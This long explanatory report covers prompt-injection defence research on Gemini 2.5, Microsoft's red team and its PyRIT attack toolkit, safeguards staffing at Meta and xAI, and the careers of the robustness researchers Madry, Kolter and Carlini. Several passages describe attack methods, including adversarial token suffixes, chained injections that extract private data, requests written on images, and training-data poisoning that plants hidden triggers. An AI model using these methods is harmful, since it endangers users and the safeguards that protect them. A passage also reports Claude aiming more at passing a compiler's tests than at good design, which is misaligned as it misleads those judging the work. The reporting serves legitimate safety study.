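Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47 percent, but the average success rate fell by 47 percentage points, from 89.4 percent to 42.1 percent. The average also makes Gemini 2.5 look safer than it was, because about 60 percent of the improvement came from one attack method, Beam Search, and a real attacker would choose whichever method worked best. The success rate of the best method fell by almost half for email and hardly at all for the calendar.

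The researchers suggest that Gemini 2.5 was less resistant to the attacks written in ordinary language partly because it was more capable. A model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better, and the researchers had found some newer versions of Gemini easier to attack than older ones.

The researchers also tried triggers made for Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5. The triggers' success rate fell from 92 percent to 18 percent. The researchers admit that if they had stopped there, they would have thought Gemini 2.5 much more robust than it was.

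When the team combined Gemini 2.5 with the warning, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6 to 6.2 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent when the older model was given the warning, so most of the protection in this case came from a short instruction. Google could not just add the same instruction to its products, because it would get in the way of someone who wants Gemini to send his passport number to a travel agent. The team also suspects that the warning would be less effective against attacks with several steps.

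### What the paper left out

Google DeepMind published only part of its evaluation. The full evaluation also covered other functions and kinds of harm, such as making payments from the user's account. The paper says that the published results are representative, but readers cannot check this.

The researchers tested the model without the filters and other protections used in Google's products. The percentages therefore do not show how often an attack on a Gemini user would succeed. The researchers also did not repeat their full tests of triggers in JSON, a structured data format, on Gemini 2.5, although earlier models had shown similar resistance to such triggers. All the attacks were meant to cause a single extra function call, and most of the work involved text rather than images or sound.

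The more serious limitation is that the team used the same three attack methods to produce the training data and to test the result, so Gemini 2.5 may have learned to resist those methods in particular. The paper acknowledges that the model's protection against unknown attacks cannot be measured, and recommends adding defences outside the model. One such defence is CaMeL, which treats the language model as an untrusted part of the system. Four of the researchers on the Gemini paper had also helped to develop CaMeL, which they published in March 2025.

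Despite these gaps, the paper explains how each attack works, and its appendices include example triggers and a full prompt containing one.

### Does the paper contradict the reported rules?

The paper reports a 94.6 percent success rate against a current model, which shows that Google DeepMind still let its researchers publish some weaknesses in Gemini. This rules out the broadest reading of the Financial Times story, that the company no longer allowed such publication at all. The company also did not hold these results for six months, since the version of Gemini 2.5 named in the paper is dated April 17, 2025, and the paper came out on May 20.

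The paper fits a narrower reading of the stricter review quite well, because reviewers worried about competitors or the company's image would have had little reason to stop it. The researchers did not attack any competitor's model or compare Gemini's security with a rival's. The one comparison with other companies' models was flattering, since Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public ranking of general ability. Google DeepMind presented the paper as an account of how it had made Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date". Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* had already described part of the method, so there was less left to protect.

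A harder test would be a paper showing that Gemini was easier to attack than ChatGPT or Claude, or one describing a serious flaw in a rival's product. The 2023 paper on ChatGPT described such a flaw, but it was published too early to be much evidence about the later rules. Published papers are also weak evidence about a review process because they exclude any that reviewers stopped. The seven scientists' account therefore has not been refuted on most points, though it rests on one newspaper's reporting.

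### Since May 2025

Google's next account of Gemini's defences, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025), covers the product as a whole. It describes the hardened model as one layer among several, alongside safeguards in the surrounding software and separate models that scan for malicious instructions. The researchers had recommended a similar approach. The later post on Workspace describes how Google keeps looking for new attacks with both human and automated red teams.

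The more important publication was *The Attacker Moves Second*, the 2025 study that used adaptive attacks to break a series of published defences. Its first author, Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the Gemini paper, and both papers reach the same conclusion about tests with fixed attacks. The later study tested 12 defences, compared with eight in the Gemini paper, and covered jailbreaks as well as prompt injections.

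Google does not appear to have announced any change to the publication rules by November 2026, and Nolan mentioned none when describing them that August. The same month, Demis Hassabis, who had run the division since the merger, handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. A new leader could change the rules without telling the public, since the company has never published them in full.

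Google did change a different restriction on what its researchers may say. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had just resigned, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said the clause banned criticism of the company forever. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, dozens of British staff joined an internal discussion of the clause. An executive told them on October 30 that Google would not enforce it against people who left. The company has since dropped the lifelong term for new employees but has not changed existing contracts.

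The clause could discourage a former employee from saying that the company had blocked a paper, though it does not directly affect whether a paper passes review. British law voids such a clause where it would prevent whistleblowing that meets certain conditions, including a reasonable belief that the disclosure is in the public interest. A researcher whose paper on a chatbot's flaws was never published might not be sure that their complaint qualified.

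## Red teams and safety staff at Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Work against misuse developed differently at Microsoft, Meta and xAI than at OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft set up an AI red team years before ChatGPT came out and gave it far more to test afterwards. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, which left its safeguards staff with little control over the models after release. It then launched a closed model in 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly had two or three people on its AI safety team for most of 2025.

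### Microsoft's red team before and after ChatGPT

Microsoft officially established its AI Red Team in 2018, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), though CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) says Ram Shankar Siva Kumar launched it in 2019. The team first looked for ordinary security holes and ways to fool older machine learning models. Siva Kumar recalled how few people worked in the field then. When GPT-4 arrived, the team's existing attacks stopped working, and it had to rebuild its tools.

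In 2021 the team focused on application security. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, Microsoft began connecting language models to search, databases and other tools, and the team increasingly tested for harmful content, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, as well as data theft.

From 2021 to October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 80 operations, as it calls its testing exercises, on more than 100 products. It carried out 67 in 2024, according to the news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). If Microsoft counted operations the same way throughout, more than half of the first 80 or so probably took place in 2024. The counts don't quite agree, however, because in October 2024 *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the team's testing software, already claimed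 more than 100 operations.

The 100-product paper does not give the red team's size, which can't be inferred from the number of operations because the team was also automating parts of the work. Microsoft has published a staff figure for a much larger group. The number of people working on responsible AI rose from 350 to 400 in 2023, according to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024). More than half of them worked on it full-time, and some of those added were existing employees.

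The team's skills have widened, and by 2026 its members included a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. Its head told SC Media in 2025 that members were fluent in 17 languages.

### What Microsoft's testers found

A red-team operation starts with a harm the team wants to prevent. The testers consider what the system can do and where people will use it, then work backwards to the ways someone could cause that harm. The same language model needs closer testing if a hospital uses it to summarise patient records than if a novelist uses it for ideas.

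The testers also imitate users who aren't hostile. In one operation, they played users in distress, including someone who had lost a relative or friend. In another, they gave an image generator prompts that didn't mention gender, such as "a secretary" and "a boss", ran each one 50 times, and labelled by hand whether the images showed men or women.

Microsoft's testers found that simple attacks often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks, such as those that alter an image's pixels to fool a classifier, take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model. The testers had more success against a vision model by writing a harmful request on an image. The model usually refused such requests as text but often complied when they appeared in an image.

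Other attacks combined several weaknesses in a product. In one operation, testers used prompt injections in a less common language to discover which internal functions the product could call. They then used another injection to generate a program that called those functions, and ran it to extract private data. Tests of the language model alone would have missed a flaw in a video-processing product, whose outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program, could have let a malicious file reach internal systems.

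Bullwinkel and colleagues support these findings with five case studies rather than success rates or direct comparisons between methods. The case studies don't show how often a gradient-based attack would have found something the testers missed, and a team that relies on simple methods will mostly find the flaws those methods reveal. But the finding fits Rando and colleagues' observation that skilled people still outperform automated attacks on language models.

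Microsoft's larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. Google's researchers later suspected the same of Gemini 2.5. In Phi-3.5, safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, although it might not carry over as well to languages with less training data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not think anyone can make AI systems completely secure. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth. The red team finds the risks and leaves fixing them to product teams.

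### An open tool for attacking models

PyRIT, short for Python Risk Identification Toolkit, grew out of scripts Microsoft's red team had written for single operations. In one common setup, a tester gives a goal to a language model that acts as the attacker. PyRIT can translate the attacker's message or turn it into an image before sending it to the target. A scoring program then checks whether the reply achieves the goal. If it does not, the attacking model tries again, using the conversation so far.

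Lopez Munoz and colleagues tested PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game with ten levels in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four levels. This shows that the software works, but is weak evidence of how well it would do against a well-defended product. Microsoft's team also found that language models were less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so it still needed specialists to read some of them.

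Microsoft released PyRIT under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use and modify it. It includes many attacks from academic papers. Microsoft added one of these, TAP, through a partnership with Stanford, and it was the most effective method in Google's tests of Gemini. Companies without a research group can use PyRIT to run attacks they would struggle to program themselves. So can criminals, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that PyRIT can jailbreak a model automatically. Since it mostly packages methods that were already public, releasing it probably helped defenders more than it helped skilled attackers.

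### The products the team does not test

The red team can examine only a small share of what Microsoft releases, and it concentrates on new, high-impact technology. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The red team's first 80 or so operations covered about 1.25 products each. At that rate, 100 operations would cover about 125 products, or 5 percent of the number reviewed. The periods and units don't match exactly, but most products clearly depend on tests by the people who build them.

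Microsoft's defences against prompt injection include spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues broke a version of spotlighting with adaptive attacks. Microsoft combines it with classifiers and limits on what a product may do, which should reduce the damage when an injection succeeds.

Microsoft has also paid outsiders for help. In the year to mid-2026 it worked with ten firms that had general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialised in dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. In July 2026, in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, it announced gifts for AI security research to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The laboratories may choose their own research, and their researchers remain outside the company. Microsoft did not say how much it gave.

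### Meta: safeguards without control of the model

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Before the release, a safeguards team can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and test what the model can do. To be realistic, those tests should include versions that the team has trained further for harmful tasks, because people who download the model can do the same. The team's strongest measure is to advise against the release, since the company can't take the weights back.

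After the release, the company cannot see what people ask the copies they run themselves, and it has no accounts to ban. It can offer a separate filter with the model, but users can leave the filter out or train the model to stop refusing. If somebody discovers a serious jailbreak, the company can publish a corrected version, but a person who wants help with a weapon will keep the old one. Firms that host the model can add their own filters and close accounts, but only for their own customers.

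Prompt injection is somewhat easier to deal with, because the person running the model is usually the one at risk and has good reason to install a filter or a corrected version. Open weights therefore weaken protection against malicious users much more than they weaken protection for ordinary users. They also make outside research easier.

Meta changed course in April 2026 with Muse Spark, the first release from its new Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as proprietary and a clean break from Llama. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Muse family would also include new open models, to which the old limits would still apply.

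Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) lists two groups as authors: the Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team in the new laboratory, and an AI Security Team. The first group's name covers work that OpenAI had long divided among several teams. The same two groups wrote the reports on two later versions of the model, in June and July.

According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), the new version reached the company's "high risk" threshold before protective measures, though not for loss of control. Meta released it because it judged that several layers of protection had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". If Meta had released the weights, it could not have relied on filters or monitoring in the same way, because users could have removed them. Keeping the model closed gave Meta's safeguards staff more ways to make a dangerous model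 acceptable to release, and perhaps also made it easier for the company to release one.

Meta used PropensityBench, a framework led by the University of Maryland, to test how Muse Spark behaves under simulated operational pressure (UMIACS, *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model*, 2026).

None of this shows whether Meta employed more safeguards staff than before. The reports credit teams rather than individuals, so even a rough count of authors is impossible. They also don't show whether Meta hired new people for these teams or moved them from elsewhere in the company.

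### xAI: two or three people

xAI's AI safety team had just two or three members for most of 2025, according to two unnamed people cited in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. The reporters wrote that similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of members. Musk and xAI did not respond to their detailed request for comment.

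The figure leaves out some people with related duties, including a small group of senior staff who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Even if the count is a little low, the team was very small for a company trying to compete with OpenAI. xAI has published a framework for managing its models' risks, but such a framework needs staff to run the tests and act on the results.

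That same December, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days from December 29, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X normally found child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal ones. This method could not reliably catch new images that Grok had made from ordinary photographs.

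A larger team alone might not have prevented this. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. The company had also relaxed its rules on sexual material as Musk pushed to make Grok more popular. Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors from Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that xAI fixed such bugs immediately. X and xAI then restricted edits to images of real people in places where such images were illegal.

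xAI tried to recruit more safety staff after the scandal. One job involved building models to detect abuse, spam and threats to children. But the company was losing people as well. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety, left in February 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported. By then half of the 12 founders had gone.

Musk reorganised xAI that month into four areas, covering Grok, coding, video and AI agents that would run a software company. Safety was not one of them, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). That alone doesn't show that xAI had no safety staff, since they can work inside other teams, as they do at OpenAI. But one former employee told Field (2026), in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that the safety team had been let go and little safety review remained. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly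 tied to safety concerns* quoted another as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Musk said xAI had parted with some people to work faster.

The reports of recruiting and dismissals could both be true, because a company can remove one team while advertising for another. They do not show how large xAI's safety staff was after February 2026.

In June 2026, a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI in a California court. He claims that he complained repeatedly about Grok's safety and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). If these allegations are true, xAI lost someone willing to raise safety problems in a year when its AI safety team had only two or three members for most of it.

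### Where the three companies differ

The staff figures from the three companies are not enough to establish a general rise in hiring. Microsoft's 400 people include many who worked on responsible AI only part of the time, xAI's two or three people belonged to a single team, and Meta's reports include no staff numbers. Neither figure is comparable with the roughly 200 people in Kolter's testimony about OpenAI. The evidence for growth is strongest at Microsoft, where the red team's workload rose by half in a year, but this is a measure of operations rather than staff.

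All three companies put generative AI into products that already had very large numbers of users, so their safety staff had to consider those products as well as the model. A model might refuse a request in a chat window and still cause harm through an email assistant or a photo editor. Microsoft had an advantage because its red team came from computer security, where testers were used to examining whole systems.

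The companies also differed in what happened after someone found a problem. Microsoft gave product teams the resources to fix what its red team found. Meta's teams could add protections to Muse Spark that they could not have enforced on a downloaded Llama model. Safety staff at X who worried about Grok had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

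## Three robustness researchers who took company roles: Madry, Kolter and Carlini

Aleksander Madry, Zico Kolter and Nicholas Carlini became known for their research in adversarial machine learning before taking roles at OpenAI or Anthropic. Only Madry went from a university to a full-time company job, and OpenAI mostly gave him work other than robustness research. Kolter joined OpenAI's board and kept his professorship at Carnegie Mellon University. Carlini moved to Anthropic after seven years at Google and continued to attack defences and publish the results.

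### Madry: training on worst-case inputs

Madry made his name with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2017 paper he wrote with four colleagues at MIT. They proposed training a classifier on the most damaging version of each image that an attacker could make. In symbols, they looked for the weights *θ* that solve

min_*θ* (1/*N*) × Σ max_*δ* *L*(*θ*, *x*_*i* + *δ*, *y*_*i*)

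Here *x*_*i* is a training image, *y*_*i* is its correct label, *δ* is a change to the pixels within the permitted limit, and *L* measures the model's error. The program first shifts the pixels step by step to make the error as large as it can, as an attacker would. It then adjusts *θ* to reduce the error on the altered image, and repeats both steps throughout training. On a standard set of small photographs, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the best model classified about 87 percent of ordinary images and about 46 percent of attacked ones correctly. That was a good result at the time, since the accuracy of many earlier defences fell to nearly zero under a proper attack.

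Google later applied the same idea to Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI applied it to its Atlas browser. Like an image classifier, a language model trained this way may learn to resist only the attacks used in training.

Madry took leave from MIT to join OpenAI in 2023. At MIT he had directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning and helped lead the AI Policy Forum. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that he set up OpenAI's Preparedness team. In May 2024 he also became one of the first members of the company's Safety and Security Committee, which then included employees as well as directors, according to Obsolete.

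Madry lost the leadership of Preparedness about two months later, and accounts differ on whether this was a demotion. OpenAI told staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning. Palazzolo thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. Sam Altman called it a "very important research project" and said Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would run the team in the meantime, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). Altman's wording suggested that the arrangement was temporary, but Madry did not get the team back.

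The timing made the move look worse. Less than a week later, Democratic senators sent Altman a letter asking how OpenAI was keeping its public promises on safety and how it checked its own progress, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The letter can't have caused the reassignment unless OpenAI knew it was coming. OpenAI said that Madry would still work on core AI safety, and Rogelberg later described safety as a related part of Madry's reasoning job.

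Little of Madry's known work at OpenAI was about attacks and defences. In October 2024 he co-wrote *MLE-bench*, which tested whether AI agents could do machine learning engineering by entering them in 75 past competitions. The best agent reached at least bronze-medal level in about 17 percent of them. Such tests help a company judge how close a model is to improving other models, but they don't make the model harder to misuse.

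Some of Madry's former doctoral students also went to OpenAI, including Dimitris Tsipras, who had co-written the 2017 paper, and Kai Xiao. Xiao co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 paper on training a model to find varied attacks, which is closer to adversarial robustness research than anything Madry is known to have done there. It is not clear whether either of them joined because of Madry.

Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced on October 19 that he was going back. He wrote that his departure "became more of a sabbatical", according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). Altman said Madry had "an excellent set of skills" for the safety and security challenges ahead. His new work, on the pace of AI progress and OpenAI's strategy, is still not closely related to robustness research. Infobae reported that he remained on leave from his professorship, so he could presumably still return to MIT.

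### Kolter: proofs, then automated jailbreaks

OpenAI (2024) credits Kolter with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. He published one of these methods in 2018 with his student Eric Wong. It calculates a region that contains every output the model could give if an attacker changed the input within a set limit. If the whole region corresponds to the correct label, no attack within that limit can work, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

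That calculation becomes impractical for large models. In 2019 Kolter, Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld published a simpler guarantee. Their system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and gives the label that the classifier chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the classifier picks the winning label with probability *p*, which must be above one half, then no change smaller than

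*R* = *σ* × Φ^−1(*p*)

can alter the system's answer. The function Φ^−1 is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For example, if *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, Φ^−1(*p*) is about 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16. In practice the researchers have to estimate *p* from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

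Both methods need a limit on what the attacker may change, and jailbreaks have no such limit. The evidence for Anthropic's classifiers and Google's hardened Gemini therefore consists of test results, which show only that particular attackers failed. Kolter's later research showed how easily a new attack could overturn such evidence.

In 2023 Kolter, his student Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They added a string of tokens, often gibberish, to the end of a forbidden request, and searched for a string that made the model likely to begin its answer with agreement, such as "Sure, here is". Because text is discrete, they used calculus only to shortlist promising token replacements, then tested a random selection, kept the best one and repeated the process. They ran the search on several requests and several open models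 at once, so that the string would not depend on the quirks of one model, and then tried it on closed models. The attack got past the safeguards of ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots, though success rates varied widely between them. A revised version of the paper lists Carlini as an author.

OpenAI put Kolter on its board on August 8, 2024, about a year after he had helped break its product's safeguards. He had never run a safeguards team, but he knew how such a team could fool itself. "We're going to need more and more automated ways to assess their safety," he said of larger AI systems, according to The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024). He had also just become head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*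 still lists him in that job.

Altman was a member of the Safety and Security Committee when Kolter joined it. Six weeks later OpenAI made the committee independent, with Kolter as chair, and Altman was no longer a member. Parisi (2024), in *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee*, reports that the other members were Quora's founder Adam D'Angelo, former Sony executive Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency.

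Kolter leads a four-person safety committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model the committee considers unsafe. The Associated Press suggested in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that he might have one of the most important roles in the technology industry. He told the agency that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which could include a chatbot that damages its users' mental health or one that helps make weapons. A week before the interview appeared, regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure its business, according to SecurityWeek's version of the story.

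In May 2026, Kolter testified in the Musk trial, where he also gave the figure of about 200 safety staff, that the committee had used its authority to delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, cites the delays as limited evidence that the non-profit in charge of OpenAI is trying to do its job. This concession is more credible because the group has been wary of the restructuring. Given the date of the testimony, the delays must have involved models before Astra, whose development OpenAI slowed that August.

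Kolter was still chair in September 2026, when the non-profit OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. Christiano, best known for alignment research, came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works on AI testing. His appointment filled a gap, since Kolter's research had dealt mainly with attackers and how models learn, and Kolter had not signed a widely publicised 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

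Kolter's appointment gave a robustness researcher a say over OpenAI's releases without adding him to its staff. His laboratory stayed at Carnegie Mellon, where his students could continue attacking OpenAI's models. But their professor now had legal duties to OpenAI and access to its confidential information, and he would have to keep the two roles separate.

### Kolter's link to Gray Swan

Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI security and tests models against attack, and is its chief technical adviser. OpenAI mentioned the advisory role when it announced his appointment. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a speaker biography from 2025, lists both his position at Gray Swan and his chairmanship of OpenAI's committee, so he held both for some time.

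Kolter has a potential financial conflict of interest. His committee helps decide whether OpenAI has tested and protected a model well enough, and Gray Swan, which he helped found, sells testing and protection for models. OpenAI has used Gray Swan's services. The system card for its o3-mini model, released in January 2025, includes results from a jailbreaking contest that Gray Swan ran. If the committee asked for more outside testing of that kind, Gray Swan could benefit.

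The conflict could also make him too lenient. A testing firm that wants to keep OpenAI as a client has some reason not to embarrass it, and if the firm's results looked too reassuring, Kolter would be judging his own company's work. Confidentiality is another problem. As a director, Kolter learns about OpenAI's unreleased models and their weaknesses, and some of that information could be valuable to Gray Swan, whose tests Anthropic has also used.

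None of this is evidence that he has done anything improper. Few people understand attacks on language models well enough to oversee OpenAI, and many of them have worked for a company in the field. A rule against all such ties would leave the committee with members who had to take the staff's word on technical questions.

Neither Kolter nor OpenAI seems to have answered the specific concern in public. The closest reply is Kolter's argument, in a syndicated story carried by The Bradford Era when he was appointed, that AI companies can't do all of their own auditing. He is surely right, but this only supports hiring outside testers in general and leaves open who should choose them or profit from them. OpenAI partly addressed the concern by disclosing the advisory role, which lets readers take the connection into account. But OpenAI didn't mention in the announcement any rule that would keep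 Kolter out of decisions involving Gray Swan, though it may have one, as boards often handle such matters through internal policies.

Another Gray Swan founder, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, decided to divest his stake in the company in July 2024 after critics said he could profit from a California AI safety bill he was supporting.

A less drastic solution for Kolter would be to stay out of any decision to hire Gray Swan and let the other members judge its results. Before September 2026, he was the committee's only machine learning researcher, so this would have left a disputed jailbreak test to members less able than he was to spot a flaw in it. That is less of a problem with Christiano on the committee.

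### Carlini: breaking published defences

Carlini built his reputation by showing that other researchers' defences did not work. In 2017 he and David Wagner, his doctoral adviser at the University of California, Berkeley, broke a leading method called defensive distillation. The next year, he and Anish Athalye worked with Wagner to examine nine defences accepted at a single conference. They found that seven worked mainly by disrupting the attacker's calculations. For example, a defence might add a step that could not be differentiated, so the attacker could not calculate which way to shift each pixel. The researchers used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the direction, then tried the altered image on the real model. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one in part. Madry's adversarial training, also among the nine, did not have this fault and held up about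 as well as claimed.

In 2020 Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Madry broke 13 more defences, most of which had supposedly already survived adaptive attacks. In remarks that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted in 2024, Carlini said that researchers in the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and had made very little progress on one small problem. He told alignment researchers that their problem was harder and that they might have less time.

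### Why Carlini chose a developer

Carlini explained his move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in a blog post on March 5, 2025. He had joined Google Brain in 2018, straight after his doctorate, and called it a dream job. By 2025 he had concluded that the merged laboratory's leaders no longer supported the security and privacy research he wanted to do.

Carlini's complaint rested on two beliefs about publication. He thought research on security flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", because researchers still know little about the subject and don't have time to work it out separately. He also thought scientific papers should be written for scientists, without the polish of a press release or the caution of a legal brief, and said this means accepting that the truth is not always what one would like to write. A company could publish a paper and still violate the second belief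 if its lawyers had softened the findings.

He said that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He admitted that he might have seemed from outside to be publishing without trouble, but said he had managed it only by being willing to "force my way through" whatever the rules were. A company's papers can therefore give a misleading picture of its openness, because a well-known researcher can keep publishing despite obstacles that would stop a junior colleague.

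Unlike the Financial Times's report on DeepMind's publication rules four weeks later, Carlini's post is a named, first-hand account, but it is vague. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers, blamed the leadership, and declined to describe his internal complaints because he saw no strong public interest in them. He did not mention a six-month embargo or a blocked paper. The two accounts agree on the general direction, but they may not be fully independent, since the newspaper's reporters could have read his post or spoken to him.

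Carlini spent several months choosing between joining Anthropic for a year, starting a non-profit for security research, and applying for a university post. The non-profit had several interested funders, and much of the planning was done. He considered the university only briefly.

He chose Anthropic mainly because he studies the security of large models, and at a company that trains them he could influence their design before release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people on it, which is much of what a professor or the head of a non-profit does. Finally, if the job went badly, he could quit after two months and harm only himself, whereas at a non-profit or a university he would have needed to commit for two or three years to be fair to donors and colleagues.

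The argument about influence is partly right. Outside researchers can't add their attacks to a model's training, as Google's team did with Gemini, or discover that an apparent classifier failure was a bug in the surrounding software. But Carlini could do a lot without that access. The 2023 jailbreaks came from a search on open models, and that year he helped extract ChatGPT's training data through the public service for about $200. A company job is less useful to someone who mainly wants to find weaknesses and warn people about them than to someone who wants to fix them.

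His second reason is about his own talents, and he did not claim it applied to anyone else. The third may have been too optimistic. A company job is easy to leave in principle, but researchers at Anthropic acquire shares, colleagues and unfinished projects, and after a year there, a person may find it harder to judge the company with detachment.

Carlini explained why he was leaving one large company for another. He had spent well over 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic, from its founders to junior researchers, and believed they shared his approach to publishing. He said Anthropic keeps its model training and product design private because it considers them commercial work, but publishes its safety research because it considers safety a shared problem. He also accepted that some security staff should spend their time putting known methods into products rather than writing papers.

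In a footnote, Carlini wrote that he had received "some special treatment" and didn't know whether someone else could get the same assurances, which limits how far his example can guide other people. He did not say what Anthropic had promised. A young researcher with a similar idea and no reputation might have to accept whatever the normal review process allowed, which is the position Carlini had left Google to avoid. He also wrote, "Never trust a company completely," and promised to reconsider after a year.

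### What he did at Anthropic

Carlini's publications since the move mostly support what he said he expected. In October 2025 he was the second author of a paper that broke twelve published defences, closely continuing his earlier work. The same month, he and colleagues from several institutions, including the UK AI Security Institute, reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. The number was roughly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, so an attacker would not need to control a fixed share of a larger model's training data. This is a problem for every developer, including Anthropic.

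He also kept writing essays in his own voice, including one in November 2025 on whether the benefits of large language models justify their harms. In a passage quoted by Willison, he described how malicious software could use a model to read every file on a victim's computer and write a blackmail letter based on what it found. He argued that most people would have something to hide, even though few would have the same thing.

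His best-known project of early 2026 was a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. He set a team of Claude models to work on it in parallel, and wrote about it on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Chris Lattner, who has created widely used compilers, reviewed the code and compared it to the early work of a strong team of undergraduates. He also thought Claude had aimed more at passing the tests than at good general design. The project was unrelated to defences, but it was excellent advertising and gave outsiders useful evidence of what the model could do.

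These publications do not show how free Carlini is to publish what he wants. Most of the twelve defences were other people's work, the poisoning study applied to the whole industry, and the compiler made the company's product look good, so Anthropic had no strong reason to stop any of them. A paper under his name that described a serious, embarrassing flaw in Claude's safeguards, without softened language, would be stronger evidence. His main reason for joining is even harder to check, because any change he made to a model before its release would normally leave no public trace.

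Carlini stayed beyond the planned year, which ended in March 2026. That June, Willison relayed an Axios report that Carlini, Logan Graham and Dave Orr were due to meet US Commerce Department officials in Washington. The government had imposed an export control after a jailbreak of an Anthropic model, and the company had taken models offline. Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially narrow and not universal. Axios noted that one solution would be to make the models impossible to jailbreak, though this might not be achievable, and Carlini was well placed to explain why. Orr was still head of Safeguards at the time, according to the report.

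Carlini does not seem to have explained his decision to stay as fully as his decision to join. Profile pages are little help in following his career. His profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a research scientist at Anthropic, but its text still places him at Google DeepMind.

### Others who moved, and some who stayed

These three cases are a poor guide to the field, especially since the researchers are well known partly because of the companies they joined. Other people made similar moves. Orr, an engineering director rather than an academic, went from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025. Javier Rando, a doctoral student of Tramèr's at ETH Zurich, also went to Anthropic. A new graduate taking a company job may affect a university group more than a professor leaving, since students do most of the group's experiments.

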